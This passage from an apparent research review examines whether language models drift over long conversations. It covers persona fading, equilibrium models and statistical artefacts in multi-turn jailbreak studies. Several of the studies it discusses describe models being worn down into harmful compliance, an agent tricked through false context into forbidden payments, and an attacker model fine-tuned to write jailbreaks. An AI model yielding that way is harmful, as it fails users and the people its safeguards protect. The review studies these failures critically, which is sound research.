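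Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up. Each learner starts with the same prior probability *P*(*h*) for each hypothesis *h*, which here is a possible language. After hearing data *d*, the learner calculates the posterior probability *P*(*h*|*d*) by Bayes' rule and picks a hypothesis at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that at some point in the chain the hypotheses are distributed exactly as in the prior. The probability that the next learner picks *h* is then

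Σ *P*(*d*) × *P*(*h*|*d*) = Σ *P*(*d*) × *P*(*d*|*h*)*P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*) = *P*(*h*) × Σ *P*(*d*|*h*) = *P*(*h*)

where each sum runs over all the data the learner might hear. The last sum is 1, because the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add up to 1. So once the chain has reached the prior, it stays there. As long as the chain can't get permanently stuck in one language, it will reach the prior from any starting point.

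Intuitively, the first learner's data is a single piece of evidence, while the prior acts again at every step. Giving each learner more data slows the process but doesn't change the end result.

A chain with two states shows how this might look in a conversation. Suppose a model that is in character has a 0.05 chance of slipping into its default manner on the next turn, and a model in its default manner has a 0.01 chance of going back into character. These rates are invented. In the long run, as many conversations must enter the character each turn as leave it, which gives the character a share of

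0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 1/6

The gap between the share of conversations in character and 1/6 is multiplied by 1 − 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.94 each turn. If every conversation starts in character, the share after *t* turns is 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.94ᵗ, and the gap halves in about 11 turns.

| Turns after the start | Share of conversations in character |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 11 | 59% |
| 22 | 38% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 100 | 17% |

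A 5% chance of slipping per turn would be hard to notice in a short test, but it brings the average close to its final value within 50 turns. The average changes smoothly, but in individual conversations the model stays in character for 20 turns on average and then behaves like an ordinary assistant for about 100. When conversations start in the default manner, the average rises toward the same 17%, so the starting point eventually stops mattering. Bandaru and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the order of speakers. The first speaker influenced the early rounds, but by the closing remarks it tended not to matter whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened.

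In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried the procedure on GPT-4. In one task, they gave the model a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. They drew a new age at random between 1 and that prediction, put it in a fresh prompt and repeated the process for 12 steps. The predictions settled on a plausible distribution of human lifespans. In another task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads. They used that estimate to generate the next ten flips. Chains that started with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 drifted until most estimates were close to 0 or 1. A single estimate depends mostly on the flips the model has just seen, so this tendency became obvious only through repetition.

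### What changes when the model reads the whole transcript

GPT-4 saw only the latest data in those experiments, but a chat model normally reads the whole conversation. Lestat's first reply and all the later ones are still in the context at turn 100. A model that combined all this evidence for the character by Bayes' rule would apply its prior once, not at every turn. The theorem therefore predicts a drift to the default only if information gets lost between turns.

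A sliding window loses information in this way. Reani and colleagues' models may have drifted because each reply depended only on recent conversation, even if the system prompt stayed in context. Luz de Araujo and colleagues kept the whole dialogue, so their characters must have faded for some other reason, perhaps because the models used distant text poorly.

The system prompt is a further problem, because a chain in which every learner is told to be Lestat should converge on what the model tends to do with that instruction. That could be a half-hearted Lestat, but it isn't the plain assistant. The model would return fully to its default only if the instruction also lost influence, so this explanation still depends on dilution.

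The theorem also assumes that learners choose hypotheses at random, in proportion to the hypotheses' posterior probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish show that if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis, the outcome depends on how much information passes between them as well as on the prior. Luz de Araujo and colleagues always took the most probable token, which is closer to the second case. It's not clear which description fits language models better, a question *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines. Zhu and Griffiths say the key assumption in their method is that models behave as approximately Bayesian agents, and Falck and colleagues' tests count against that assumption.

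The starting text can also have a lasting effect on a chain of model outputs. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase or translate their own last output. Some texts settled into a small set of recurring sentences, while others kept changing for as long as the experiment ran. The result depended partly on the starting sentence and on how much randomness the sampling allowed.

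Finally, a user writes half of a conversation, whereas iterated learning has no such outside speaker. Requests for recipes and itineraries suit an ordinary assistant, while an adversary's messages are meant to draw out different behavior. Iterated learning can explain how a small, constant bias builds up over many turns, but it doesn't prove that chat models must return to their defaults.

### Why would pressure move a model away from its default?

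In the studies of characters and partisans, a prompt moved the model away from its default behavior, and the model later returned to it. All three of Salmani and Lewis's models started at their default, giving safe replies to every weapons request, and then moved away from it. The reassertion view can't explain that by itself, because the models hadn't been pushed away from their default first.

By the usual definition, refusal is the default for these requests, because the models refused them before any pressure began. Someone defending the view could answer that training made helping a stronger habit than refusing, so a model that gives in after 20 turns is also reverting to its default. But if researchers choose the default only after seeing which way a model has moved, the view can explain any result. This answer is also hard to reconcile with Luz de Araujo and colleagues' finding that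 characters refused more unsafe requests after 100 turns of ordinary conversation. If helping were the stronger habit, they should have refused fewer.

A better answer is that trained defaults explain why the model returns, while something else, such as persistent requests or the model's own concessions, explains why it departs from them. The two-state chain can equally describe a model that mostly gives in. If pressure gives a refusing model a 0.05 chance of giving in each turn, and a model that has given in has a 0.01 chance of refusing again, the share of refusals will fall toward 1/6. Whether the model mostly refuses depends on these two rates, which a user who keeps pushing can change.

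This may explain why characters fade while hostile conversations keep getting worse. The instruction to be Lestat appears only once, at the top of the context, whereas an adversary renews its request every turn. If that difference is what matters, repeating the persona instruction every few turns should keep the model in character, and an assistant should begin refusing again once the user stops pushing. Salmani and Lewis's assistants did not recover when the adversary's messages began to look milder, but the pressure may never have stopped.

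## The case that drift settles at a stable level

In the two-state chain from the last section, the share of conversations in character settles at a fixed value. Dongre and colleagues propose that drift in general settles in a similar way. A model's imperfect use of the context pushes it away from the user's goal, the parts of the context that still state the goal pull it back, and its behaviour fluctuates around the level where the two balance. If they are right, a conversation of 50 turns should show no more drift than one of 20.

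The stable level may differ from the model's default, whereas on the reassertion view, models with an assigned persona converge on how they answer without one. Salmani and Lewis measured a decline that continued to message 101 (turn 51), which is hard to reconcile with a stable level unless drift takes a very long time to settle.

### The equilibrium model

Dongre and colleagues measure drift by comparing the tested model with a stronger one, GPT-4.1, which reads the same conversation and the original goal. At each turn, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far apart the two models' probabilities for the next token are:

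*D*ₜ = Σ *q*ₜ(*y*) × ln[*q*ₜ(*y*) / *p*ₜ(*y*)]

Here *q*ₜ(*y*) is the tested model's probability for token *y*, *p*ₜ(*y*) is GPT-4.1's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. It becomes large when the tested model gives high probability to tokens that GPT-4.1 gives very low probability.

The reference model, GPT-4.1, reads the same transcript, so it can drift too. Suppose the tested model has a 90% chance of refusing a request at the start and GPT-4.1 has a 95% chance, and many turns later those chances have fallen to 50% and 60%. If refusing and complying are the only options, the divergence is 0.02 both times, even though both models have become much less likely to refuse. A flat line therefore means that the divergence between the two models is stable, but either model's behaviour may still be changing.

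The divergence changes from one turn to the next according to

*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ

where *g* is the systematic push, *η*ₜ is random variation no larger than *ε*, and *δ*ₜ is the effect of any correction, such as a reminder of the goal. The equilibrium, *D*\*, is the divergence at which the expected change is zero. If *D*\* is 10 and each turn halves the distance to it, a conversation that starts at 2 goes to 6, 8, 9 and 9.5, and one that starts at 18 goes to 14, 12, 11 and 10.5.

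Dongre and colleagues also give a limit on how far a conversation can be from the equilibrium:

|*D*ₜ − *D*\*| ≤ *λ*ᵗ × |*D*₀ − *D*\*| + (*ε* − *δ̄*) / (1 − *λ*)

The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the distance that remains after each turn (0.5 in the example), and *δ̄* is the average strength of the corrections. The term with *λ*ᵗ is the influence of the starting point, which fades. The rest is how far random variation can keep the conversation from its equilibrium. With *λ* at 0.5, *ε* at 1 and no corrections, that distance is at most 2.

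The derivation of this bound assumes that *λ* is below 1, which amounts to assuming that drift settles. The formula also fails when *δ̄* is larger than *ε*, because after enough turns it requires a negative distance. Dongre and colleagues expect reminders to lower the equilibrium under this same condition. They offer the bound only as an illustration, so the case for a stable level depends on their experiments.

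### Rewriting a passage and playing a customer

In the rewriting task, a model had to summarise a passage in exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and in 100 to 200 words. Over eight turns, the user kept adding requests that conflicted with those rules, such as making the text more conversational or including a personal anecdote. The tested models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B, and their divergence from GPT-4.1 fluctuated without a sustained rise. Dongre and colleagues report that all the models changed their behaviour at turn 8, when the instructions had become impossible to reconcile, but the test ended there.

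The other experiment used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations about shop orders and airline bookings. The tested models played customers, each with a goal and a personality. Drift here meant departing from the customer's instructions. In one example, a customer gave the agent their date of birth when they were supposed to keep it private. Again, the divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range.

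In these conversations, reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the divergence, averaged over all turns, by 6–12%, depending on the model, and raised the average scores from a judge model, OpenAI's o1, by 16–27%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average score rose from 2.69 to 3.42 out of 5. A third measure, the similarity in meaning between the tested model's messages and GPT-4.1's, fell slightly for two of the three models. Another table in the same paper gives much lower divergences and judge scores above 4 for a similar comparison, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

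### Why a negative slope is not evidence of a restoring force

A series can stay within a range without anything pulling it back. To test for a pull, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the next change in divergence from its current value:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ + noise

They interpreted a negative slope *b* as a restoring force because it means high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. They estimated the equilibrium as −*a*/*b*, the value at which the line predicts no change.

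But rolls of a die would pass this test. A six is usually followed by a lower number and a one by a higher number, although no roll influences the next. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. For the general case, suppose each turn's divergence is a fixed mean *μ* plus independent noise *e*ₜ with variance *σ*². The change from one turn to the next is then *e*ₜ₊₁ − *e*ₜ, which has a variance of 2*σ*². Its covariance with the current value is −*σ*², because *e*ₜ appears in both, with opposite signs. Therefore

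slope = −*σ*² / *σ*² = −1

correlation = −*σ*² / (*σ* × √2*σ*) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

and *R*², the share of the variation in the changes that the line accounts for, is the square of the correlation, or 0.5.

The table compares these values with the fits for conversations without reminders. The correlations follow from the published values of *R*².

| Series | Slope | *R*² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
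| Independent noise, in theory | −1 | 0.5 | −0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 compared with itself | −0.957 | 0.494 | −0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.049 | 0.494 | −0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.432 | 0.723 | −0.85 |

Two of the three fits are almost exactly what noise would produce. The most telling is the comparison of GPT-4.1 with itself, where the method finds a "restoring force" even though there is no real divergence to correct.

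Medical researchers have made the same mistake. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) recounts that many trials of blood-pressure drugs found the largest drops in blood pressure in patients who started with the highest readings. Researchers concluded that the drugs worked better for those patients, but the pattern disappeared under more suitable analyses.

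The fits can't rule out a restoring force so strong that it removes the whole deviation within one turn, and a defender of the equilibrium model could interpret the slope of −1 that way. But if nothing carries over from one turn to the next, no drift builds up for a force to oppose, and the simpler description is that each reply varies around an average.

The steeper slope for Llama-3.1-8B doesn't support the equilibrium model either. In the equilibrium formula, *λ* equals 1 + *b*, where *b* is the slope, so *λ* is between 0 and 1 only if the slope is between −1 and 0. Of the six published fits, three without reminders and three with them, only the one for GPT-4.1 without reminders meets that condition. With reminders, the slope for Llama-3.1-8B was −2.444. Taken literally, a conversation 1 unit above the equilibrium would be 1.4 below it a turn later and 2.1 above it the turn after that,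 and the swings would keep growing.

#### What eight turns can show

Such odd values more likely arise because the fits use very few data points. All six published rank correlations are multiples of 1/28, as expected if each line was fitted to just seven changes, the number that eight turns provide. In that case, the slope of −1.432 has a standard error of about 0.4 and is only about one standard error from −1.

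Short series also bias the slope downwards. *Moment approximation for least squares estimators in dynamic regression models* (Kiviet and Phillips, 2003) studies this bias for a *random walk*, a series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. A random walk has no equilibrium, so the true slope is zero. The fitted slope is still negative on average, because the line is fitted around the average of the observed values, and a short walk tends to look as if it is returning to that average.

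The bias is easy to calculate for random walks of eight readings in which every step is either +1 or −1. There are 2⁷, or 128, such walks. Fitting the line to each gives an average slope of −0.57, and 30 of them give a slope of −1 or steeper. Adding more conversations reduces the scatter but not necessarily the bias. If the researcher fits one common slope but allows each conversation its own average, the estimate for random walks of this length approaches −0.375 as conversations are added. Tests for random walks in collections of short series, such as one described in the manual for the statistics program Stata, therefore use a corrected benchmark instead of zero.

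Errors in measuring the divergence add to the problem. A reading that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one, even if the true divergence is rising steadily. Ecologists face this problem when they test whether crowding limits a population, much as a restoring force would limit drift. *Estimation of Density-Dependent Mortality of Juvenile Bivalves in the Wadden Sea* warns that measurement error exaggerates the apparent effect of crowding.

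The observation that divergence did not grow uncontrollably over a few turns still holds, and it is useful evidence against the idea that small errors must compound quickly. But it comes from formatting and customer service tasks, not safety tasks, and from models that were already old in 2025. Eight noisy readings also couldn't reveal a change as slow as the decline Salmani and Lewis found after turn 6.

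### What reminders do

The reminder results are better evidence than the slopes, because Dongre and colleagues intervened and compared the outcomes. They describe the effect as a consistent downward shift in the equilibrium, but in their fits the estimated equilibrium with reminders rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B and fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Given how much the readings vary, the rise is too small to suggest that reminders did any harm. The fall is larger, but still less than two standard errors if each average is based on eight readings.

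Lowering a stable level is also different from correcting drift temporarily. In the model, a slope near −1 means that a correction at turn 4 wears off by turn 5, unless the reminder changes the equilibrium itself. Dongre and colleagues found that divergence in the customer conversations usually dropped immediately after a reminder, but in some cases drift resumed later.

In a larger experiment with newer models, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, or 14 turns. Every two turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Some students received a two-sentence reminder to follow their persona, and others received the full persona description again. The software removed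 either prompt after the student's next reply.

Without any prompts, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. It dropped fastest at first, then kept falling by about 2.4 points every two turns until the end. The short reminders slowed this later decline by 22–27%, and the full description slowed it by 35–38%. So repeating the instruction helps a model stay in character, as the last section suggested, but three to five repetitions were not enough to stop the drift.

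The benefit of prompting on the fixed schedule was mostly temporary. Scores barely changed over intervals that included a prompt (−0.6 points with the short reminder and +0.8 with the full description) but fell by about 5 points over intervals without one. Part of that difference is due to timing, because the intervals without a prompt include the steep initial drop. The most effective method used a separate model to compare the student's recent behaviour with its early behaviour and write specific instructions for correcting the difference. This cut the rate of decline by 87%, but Leins and colleagues did not test whether the specific wording, the new information or the monitoring was responsible.

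Leins and colleagues say their results don't directly contradict a stable level, because they measured changes from the student's own early behaviour instead of divergence from another model. In a customer-service conversation, the agent's questions may also keep bringing the customer back to the goal, while the friend in their experiment never restated the persona. If that explains the difference, the supposed restoring force comes partly from the other speaker, and an adversary who keeps steering the conversation towards a harmful goal would push in the opposite direction.

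### A plateau that starts almost immediately

The best independent evidence for a plateau comes from models acting as judges. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use. Each question came after 5, 10, 20 or 50 others whose answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier answers shifted the new ones by about five percentage points on average, and 50 questions had no more effect than five. Temkit notes that this fits the equilibrium account.

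The result also fits a simpler account, in which the model responds to the proportion of "no" answers instead of their number. About nine-tenths of the answers pointed the same way in both the short and the long histories, so the effect would be the same at both lengths without any force holding it there. In a hostile conversation, the proportion of concessions can keep rising, so drift could continue under this account. A researcher could separate the two accounts by holding the number of "no" answers constant and varying the number of other turns.

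### Conversations that end with similar harm scores

*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of evidence that conversations settle. The study began with 398 requests that sound harmful but have an innocent purpose. For example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and later explains that it's for a marketing course. The conversations ran for two to six turns (4 to 12 messages). In some, the simulated user explained the purpose, while in others the user only complained, rephrased the request or made remarks like "I see". A judge model scored the harmfulness of every reply from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as harmful.

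Zheng and colleagues divided the conversations with explanations into three groups by how useful the first reply was for the user's real purpose. All three groups ended with harm scores between 3.0 and 3.3. The researchers conclude that a firm refusal at the start gives no lasting safety advantage.

Regression to the mean could produce much of this convergence. A single reply's usefulness depends partly on chance, and the luck that put a conversation in a particular group doesn't carry over to later turns. The groups would therefore become more alike even if the first reply had no influence on later ones. The groups also reflect usefulness rather than safety. A first reply can contain none of the useful information without being a refusal, and two groups that differ greatly in usefulness may not differ much in harm at the start.

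The way Zheng and colleagues score conversations adds to the effect. A conversation's harm score is the highest score of any reply, so it can never fall below the score of the first one. Suppose that each reply independently has an even chance of scoring 1 or 3, and that a conversation has four replies, the average in this study. Conversations that start with a 3 have a final score of 3. Those that start with a 1 still reach 3 in seven cases out of eight, because three replies remain, and their final score averages 2.75. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 2 points to 0.25, even though no reply depends on an earlier one.

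Neither effect explains why the average harm of individual replies rose as the conversations went on, from 1.72 to 2.56 when users explained themselves and to 2.01 when they did not. The explanations probably made the models more forthcoming, and some of that increase may be appropriate because these users had harmless purposes.

The study's regression also contradicts the claim that conversations end up equally harmful however safely they start. Each extra point of harm in the first reply predicts 0.56 extra points in the conversation's final score when the model, number of turns and number of explanations are the same. If conversations converged completely, this figure would be 0. The three groups can still have similar scores, because a first reply's harmfulness can predict the outcome even if its usefulness does not. But part of the 0.56 is automatic, because the final score is the maximum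 over all replies, including the first. In the invented example, the same calculation gives 0.125 even though the replies are independent. Comparing the first reply's score with the last one's would avoid this problem.

The scores of 3.0 to 3.3 are also averages across 14 models. When users explained their purpose, the models' final scores ranged from 2.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 3.9 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and three others. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 1.5 points after the first reply to 1.8 at the end, so the models did not converge.

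## The case that the adversary and the stopping rule create the pattern

In Zheng and colleagues' study, the scoring method alone made groups of conversations look more alike. The design of an experiment can also create a rising or falling curve, even if the model would answer any given message the same way at turn 1 and turn 50. A persistent adversary gets many chances to catch a rare lapse. If each conversation ends at its first lapse, the conversations that last longest are mostly those that were hardest to break from the start. The adversary is usually a language model too, and its messages can become stronger or weaker as the conversation goes on.

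Someone who holds this view can accept that models sometimes drift, but would not conclude that a curve shows drift until researchers had ruled out these effects.

### Repeated tries

Suppose each reply has the same chance *p* of being unsafe, whatever came before. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply after *n* turns is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5% chance per turn, 40% of conversations have failed by turn 10, although the model is no weaker at turn 10 than at turn 1. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) illustrates the effect with chances of 1%, 3% and 5%, for which the formula gives these values:

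| Chance per reply | Failed by turn 1 | Failed by turn 10 | Failed by turn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 3% | 3% | 26% | 78% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |

Real tries aren't independent. If a model always refuses one request and always answers another, repeating either one won't change the result. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore warns that near-copies of one request, independent variations on it and messages from an adaptive adversary will each produce a different curve.

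Repeating a request can eventually produce a harmful answer, even without a conversation. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered each of 50 identically worded harmful requests 100 times. By manual inspection, about 42% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. If all 50 were equally likely to succeed, a chance of only about 0.5% per try would produce that figure. More likely, some requests succeeded fairly often and others almost never.

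Repeated tries can't explain the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured, because extra tries don't lower the safe-response rate at a given turn.

A researcher could measure what a conversation adds by comparing one 20-turn conversation with 20 fresh single-turn conversations. Published attack methods seldom allow this comparison. According to *MT-JailBench* (2026), one method may beat another simply because it was allowed more tries.

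In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attempts from a public contest in which people tried to trick an AI agent into sending money to recipients its rules did not allow. Uchibeke ran the attempts on 14 models, once with only the last message and once with the whole sequence of messages. Where the rules allowed some recipients and not others, and no outside check blocked the payments, the last message alone led to 10 forbidden payments in 39,324 runs, while the whole sequence led to 130 in 37,518.

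Almost all of that difference came from one family of attacks that relied on false information in the conversation. Those attacks led to 1 forbidden payment with the last message alone and 112 with the whole sequence. All the other attacks together led to 9 and 18, respectively. The longer version also gave the models more chances to pay, so repeated tries may explain part of even that small gap. Uchibeke works for APort Technologies, and the paper promotes a payment check that the company developed, but the comparison between short and long versions doesn't depend on that check.

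Conversation history can itself make models perform worse on reasoning tasks. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini succeeded at the final turn on 90% of 48 tasks from a fresh start, but on only 69% when its earlier replies stayed in the context. Mistral-7B fell from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's drop of 10 percentage points could have been chance. Extra tries can't explain these losses, since only the final turn counted in both versions. But the tasks tested reasoning, and a model that reasons worse won't necessarily refuse less.

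### Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn figures

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) is one of the larger comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang tested 15 commercial models with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. Both researchers work at Cisco, which sells a security product for AI systems and says it designed the study partly to inform that product.

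The last column of the table below, which is not from Cisco, gives the number of independent tries that would produce the multi-turn figure if each try were as likely to succeed as a single prompt.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | 5 |
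| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | 2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | none, because the rate fell |

About ten tries would be enough to produce GPT-5.4's ninefold increase, even if the model's resistance never weakened. Conley and Chang gave the attacker one prompt and one reply in each single-turn test. They don't report equalising the number of tries or state how many turns a multi-turn attack lasted, but they report an average of 4.8 attacks per conversation. If each "attack" was really one message within a conversation, the multi-turn figure is already a rate per try, and extra tries don't explain the increase.

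Repeated tries can't explain the whole comparison. Extra tries at the same task can only raise an attack's success rate, but rates fell by 26 to 35 percentage points for all three of Amazon's Nova models, so the two sets of attacks must have differed in something besides the number of tries. Comparisons within the multi-turn test avoid this problem. For example, the success rate of attacks on Grok fell by half when the model reasoned before answering, and both versions faced the same test.

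### Stopping at the first failure

Suppose researchers run 800 conversations and end each one at its first failure. In half of them, the model has a 50% chance of failing at each turn, and in the other half it never fails. These probabilities stay constant throughout each conversation.

| Turn | Conversations remaining | Of these, able to fail | First failures | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 400 | 200 | 25% |
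| 2 | 600 | 200 | 100 | 17% |
| 3 | 500 | 100 | 50 | 10% |
| 4 | 450 | 50 | 25 | 6% |

The hazard drops from 25% to 6% in four turns because the fragile conversations are no longer counted after their first unsafe reply, not because the model learns to resist. If the researchers had let every conversation continue, the unsafe rate would have stayed at 25%, an average of 200 of the 800 conversations at each turn.

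The same thing happens whenever conversations differ in their fixed chance of failing. If *h*ₜ is the hazard at turn *t*, and *V*ₜ is the variance of those chances among the conversations that remain, then

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ − *V*ₜ / (1 − *h*ₜ)

At turn 1 in the example, half the chances are 0.5 and half are 0. Their variance is 0.0625, so the next hazard is 0.25 − 0.0625/0.75, or 17%. Variance is never negative, so this kind of selection can lower the hazard but never raise it. A rising hazard would therefore be good evidence that the model, the adversary or the judge had changed.

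In Tang and colleagues' test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the hazard held steady through turn 10. Selection should have lowered it, since the questions surely differed in difficulty. The steady hazard is therefore a hint that continued pressure was raising the risk in the remaining conversations, though only 50 were left after turn 5.

In Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations, the hazard fell steeply between turns 2 and 3. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 54% had their first unsafe reply at turn 2. Of the rest, 17% had theirs at turn 3. Selection may account for much of that drop, although the scripted messages also differed from turn to turn. The overall unsafe rate also fell between those two turns, and selection can't explain that fall because all 4,000 conversations continued to the end.

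#### Who is left after ten refusals

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots with a stopping rule in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. A scripted user mentioned suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion to seek outside help. This phase ended when the chatbot stopped suggesting outside help, or after ten refusals. Nepal and colleagues say it's unclear how long a chatbot should persist, so stopping isn't always a failure, but the same arithmetic applies either way.

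Of 2,550 conversations, 698 (27%) still included a recommendation of outside help after the tenth refusal. At a constant rate, that would be a loss of about 12% per refusal. But eight of the chatbots dropped the recommendation after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, so those eight alone account for a loss of at least 24% at that point.

The mix of chatbots changed as the conversations went on. Five of the 17 (two versions of Gemini Flash, two of GPT-5.6, and Grok 4.7) accounted for 29% of the conversations at the start and 86% of those that lasted through all ten refusals. In pooled data, chatbots would appear to hold on more firmly as refusals accumulated, largely because the ones that gave up early had dropped out. Nepal and colleagues avoid this by reporting each chatbot separately.

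### Survival analysis and topic shifts

Survival analysis accounts for conversations that end, but it doesn't remove selection effects. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Yubo Li, Ramayya Krishnan and Rema Padman applied the method to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5. They started with 700 exam-style questions and kept only the conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. A scripted user then challenged the answer up to eight times, for example with an emotional appeal or by claiming that experts disagreed. The event they tracked was the first wrong answer.

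They measured how far each user message moved in meaning from the one before by comparing numerical representations of the two messages. The *sudden shift* at a turn is 1 minus the cosine similarity of these representations, so it is 0 if the two point in the same direction. The *cumulative shift* is the sum of all sudden shifts so far.

Li, Krishnan and Padman's basic model multiplies a baseline risk of failure at each turn by a factor for each feature of the conversation. Sudden shifts greatly increased the risk. For GPT-4o, each one-unit increase multiplied it by about 4.7. Cumulative shift had the opposite effect. In a second kind of model, which estimates how much each feature lengthens the time to failure, cumulative shift multiplied that time by 1.4 to 2.6. They conclude that models adapt as a conversation shifts, and that the protective effect isn't a statistical artefact.

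Selection could produce that effect without any adaptation. Suppose half of the conversations are fragile and have a 50% chance of failing at a large shift, while the other half never fail, and small shifts are harmless to all. One group of conversations has a large shift at turn 2 and another has a small one. Afterwards, a third of the surviving conversations in the first group are fragile, compared with half in the second. If both groups then have a large shift at turn 3, 17% of the first group fail and 25% of the second. The group with more cumulative shift fails less often at turn 3 only because the earlier large shift removed some of its fragile conversations.

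The second kind of model doesn't settle the matter, because it uses a summary of each whole conversation. If the summary adds up shifts until the conversation fails or ends, longer conversations will have larger totals simply because they contain more turns. Long survival would then cause the large cumulative shift, rather than the reverse.

Another result in the same paper conflicts with this. The paper describes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative shift as the high-risk group, with a median survival of 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. If cumulative shift protects conversations, the ones with the most of it shouldn't fail soonest. Perhaps the paper actually grouped conversations by the model's overall prediction of risk, which would remove the contradiction.

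The finding on sudden shifts is harder to attribute to selection, since the analysis compares conversations that have all reached the same turn. But it doesn't include the type of challenge as a separate feature. A change from a mild question to a claim of expert disagreement is both a large shift and a stronger challenge, so the strength of the new message might explain the failure better than the size of the shift.

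The researchers also say that the risk of failure accelerates. If so, selection can't be the explanation, because it only lowers that risk. But their evidence is indirect. They point to models whose prediction errors shrink towards the last turn, but for one of these the error at turn 8 is exactly zero. No model predicts survival that well, so the zero more likely reflects how the analysis treated conversations that reached the turn limit.

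*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* interprets such models more cautiously, treating the estimated effects as associations among the agents that have lasted to a given step. On this reading, a feature may have changed the agents' behaviour or may only have marked which ones survived.

### ADVERSA

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) contains the most detailed record of an adversary that changed during the test. The adversary was a version of Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned on harmful requests. Ordinary models were unsuitable because their safety training led them to refuse to write attacks. In early trials, GPT-4 declined about 85% of such requests.

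The adversary pursued five harmful goals against each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with one conversation per goal and model, for a total of 15 conversations of up to ten turns each. The adversary saw the model's replies but not the scores. The same three models served as judges and rated each reply from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A conversation counted as a failure, and ended, when at least two of the three ratings were 4 or higher.

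The model failed in four of the 15 conversations, three times in round 1 and once in round 2. Claude failed twice, and Gemini and GPT-5.2 failed once each. GPT-5.2 refused at first, then complied in round 2 after the adversary reworded its request. In the other 11 conversations, scores varied in the early rounds, then settled at 1 or 2. Owiredu-Ashley calls this a "notable null result" for the erosion view and suggests that the models may have detected the persistent hostile intent and refused more firmly.

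Three of the 15 conversations (20%) failed in round 1, one of the remaining 12 (8%) failed in round 2, and none failed after that. If the chance of failure had stayed at 8% per round, about five of the remaining 11 would have failed. Hardening would explain why none did, but so would differences between the conversations. Two of the three conversations about misinformation failed and none of the three about private information did, so some combinations of goal and model may have been vulnerable from the start and the rest hardly at all.

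#### What the round-by-round scores add

*ADVERSA*, a later university version by Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, gives the median score for every round of the same 15 conversations, which makes it possible to check how much the stopping rule contributed. All 15 conversations averaged 2.5 in round 1. The nine with a score in all ten rounds averaged 1.9 in round 1 and 1.3 in round 10. So about half of the apparent fall from 2.5 to 1.3 comes from conversations dropping out of the average.

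The stopping rule doesn't explain the other half, because that fall happened within the same nine conversations. But those nine had all resisted from the beginning. Nobody knows whether the four that failed would have returned to refusing, because the researchers ended each one as soon as it failed.

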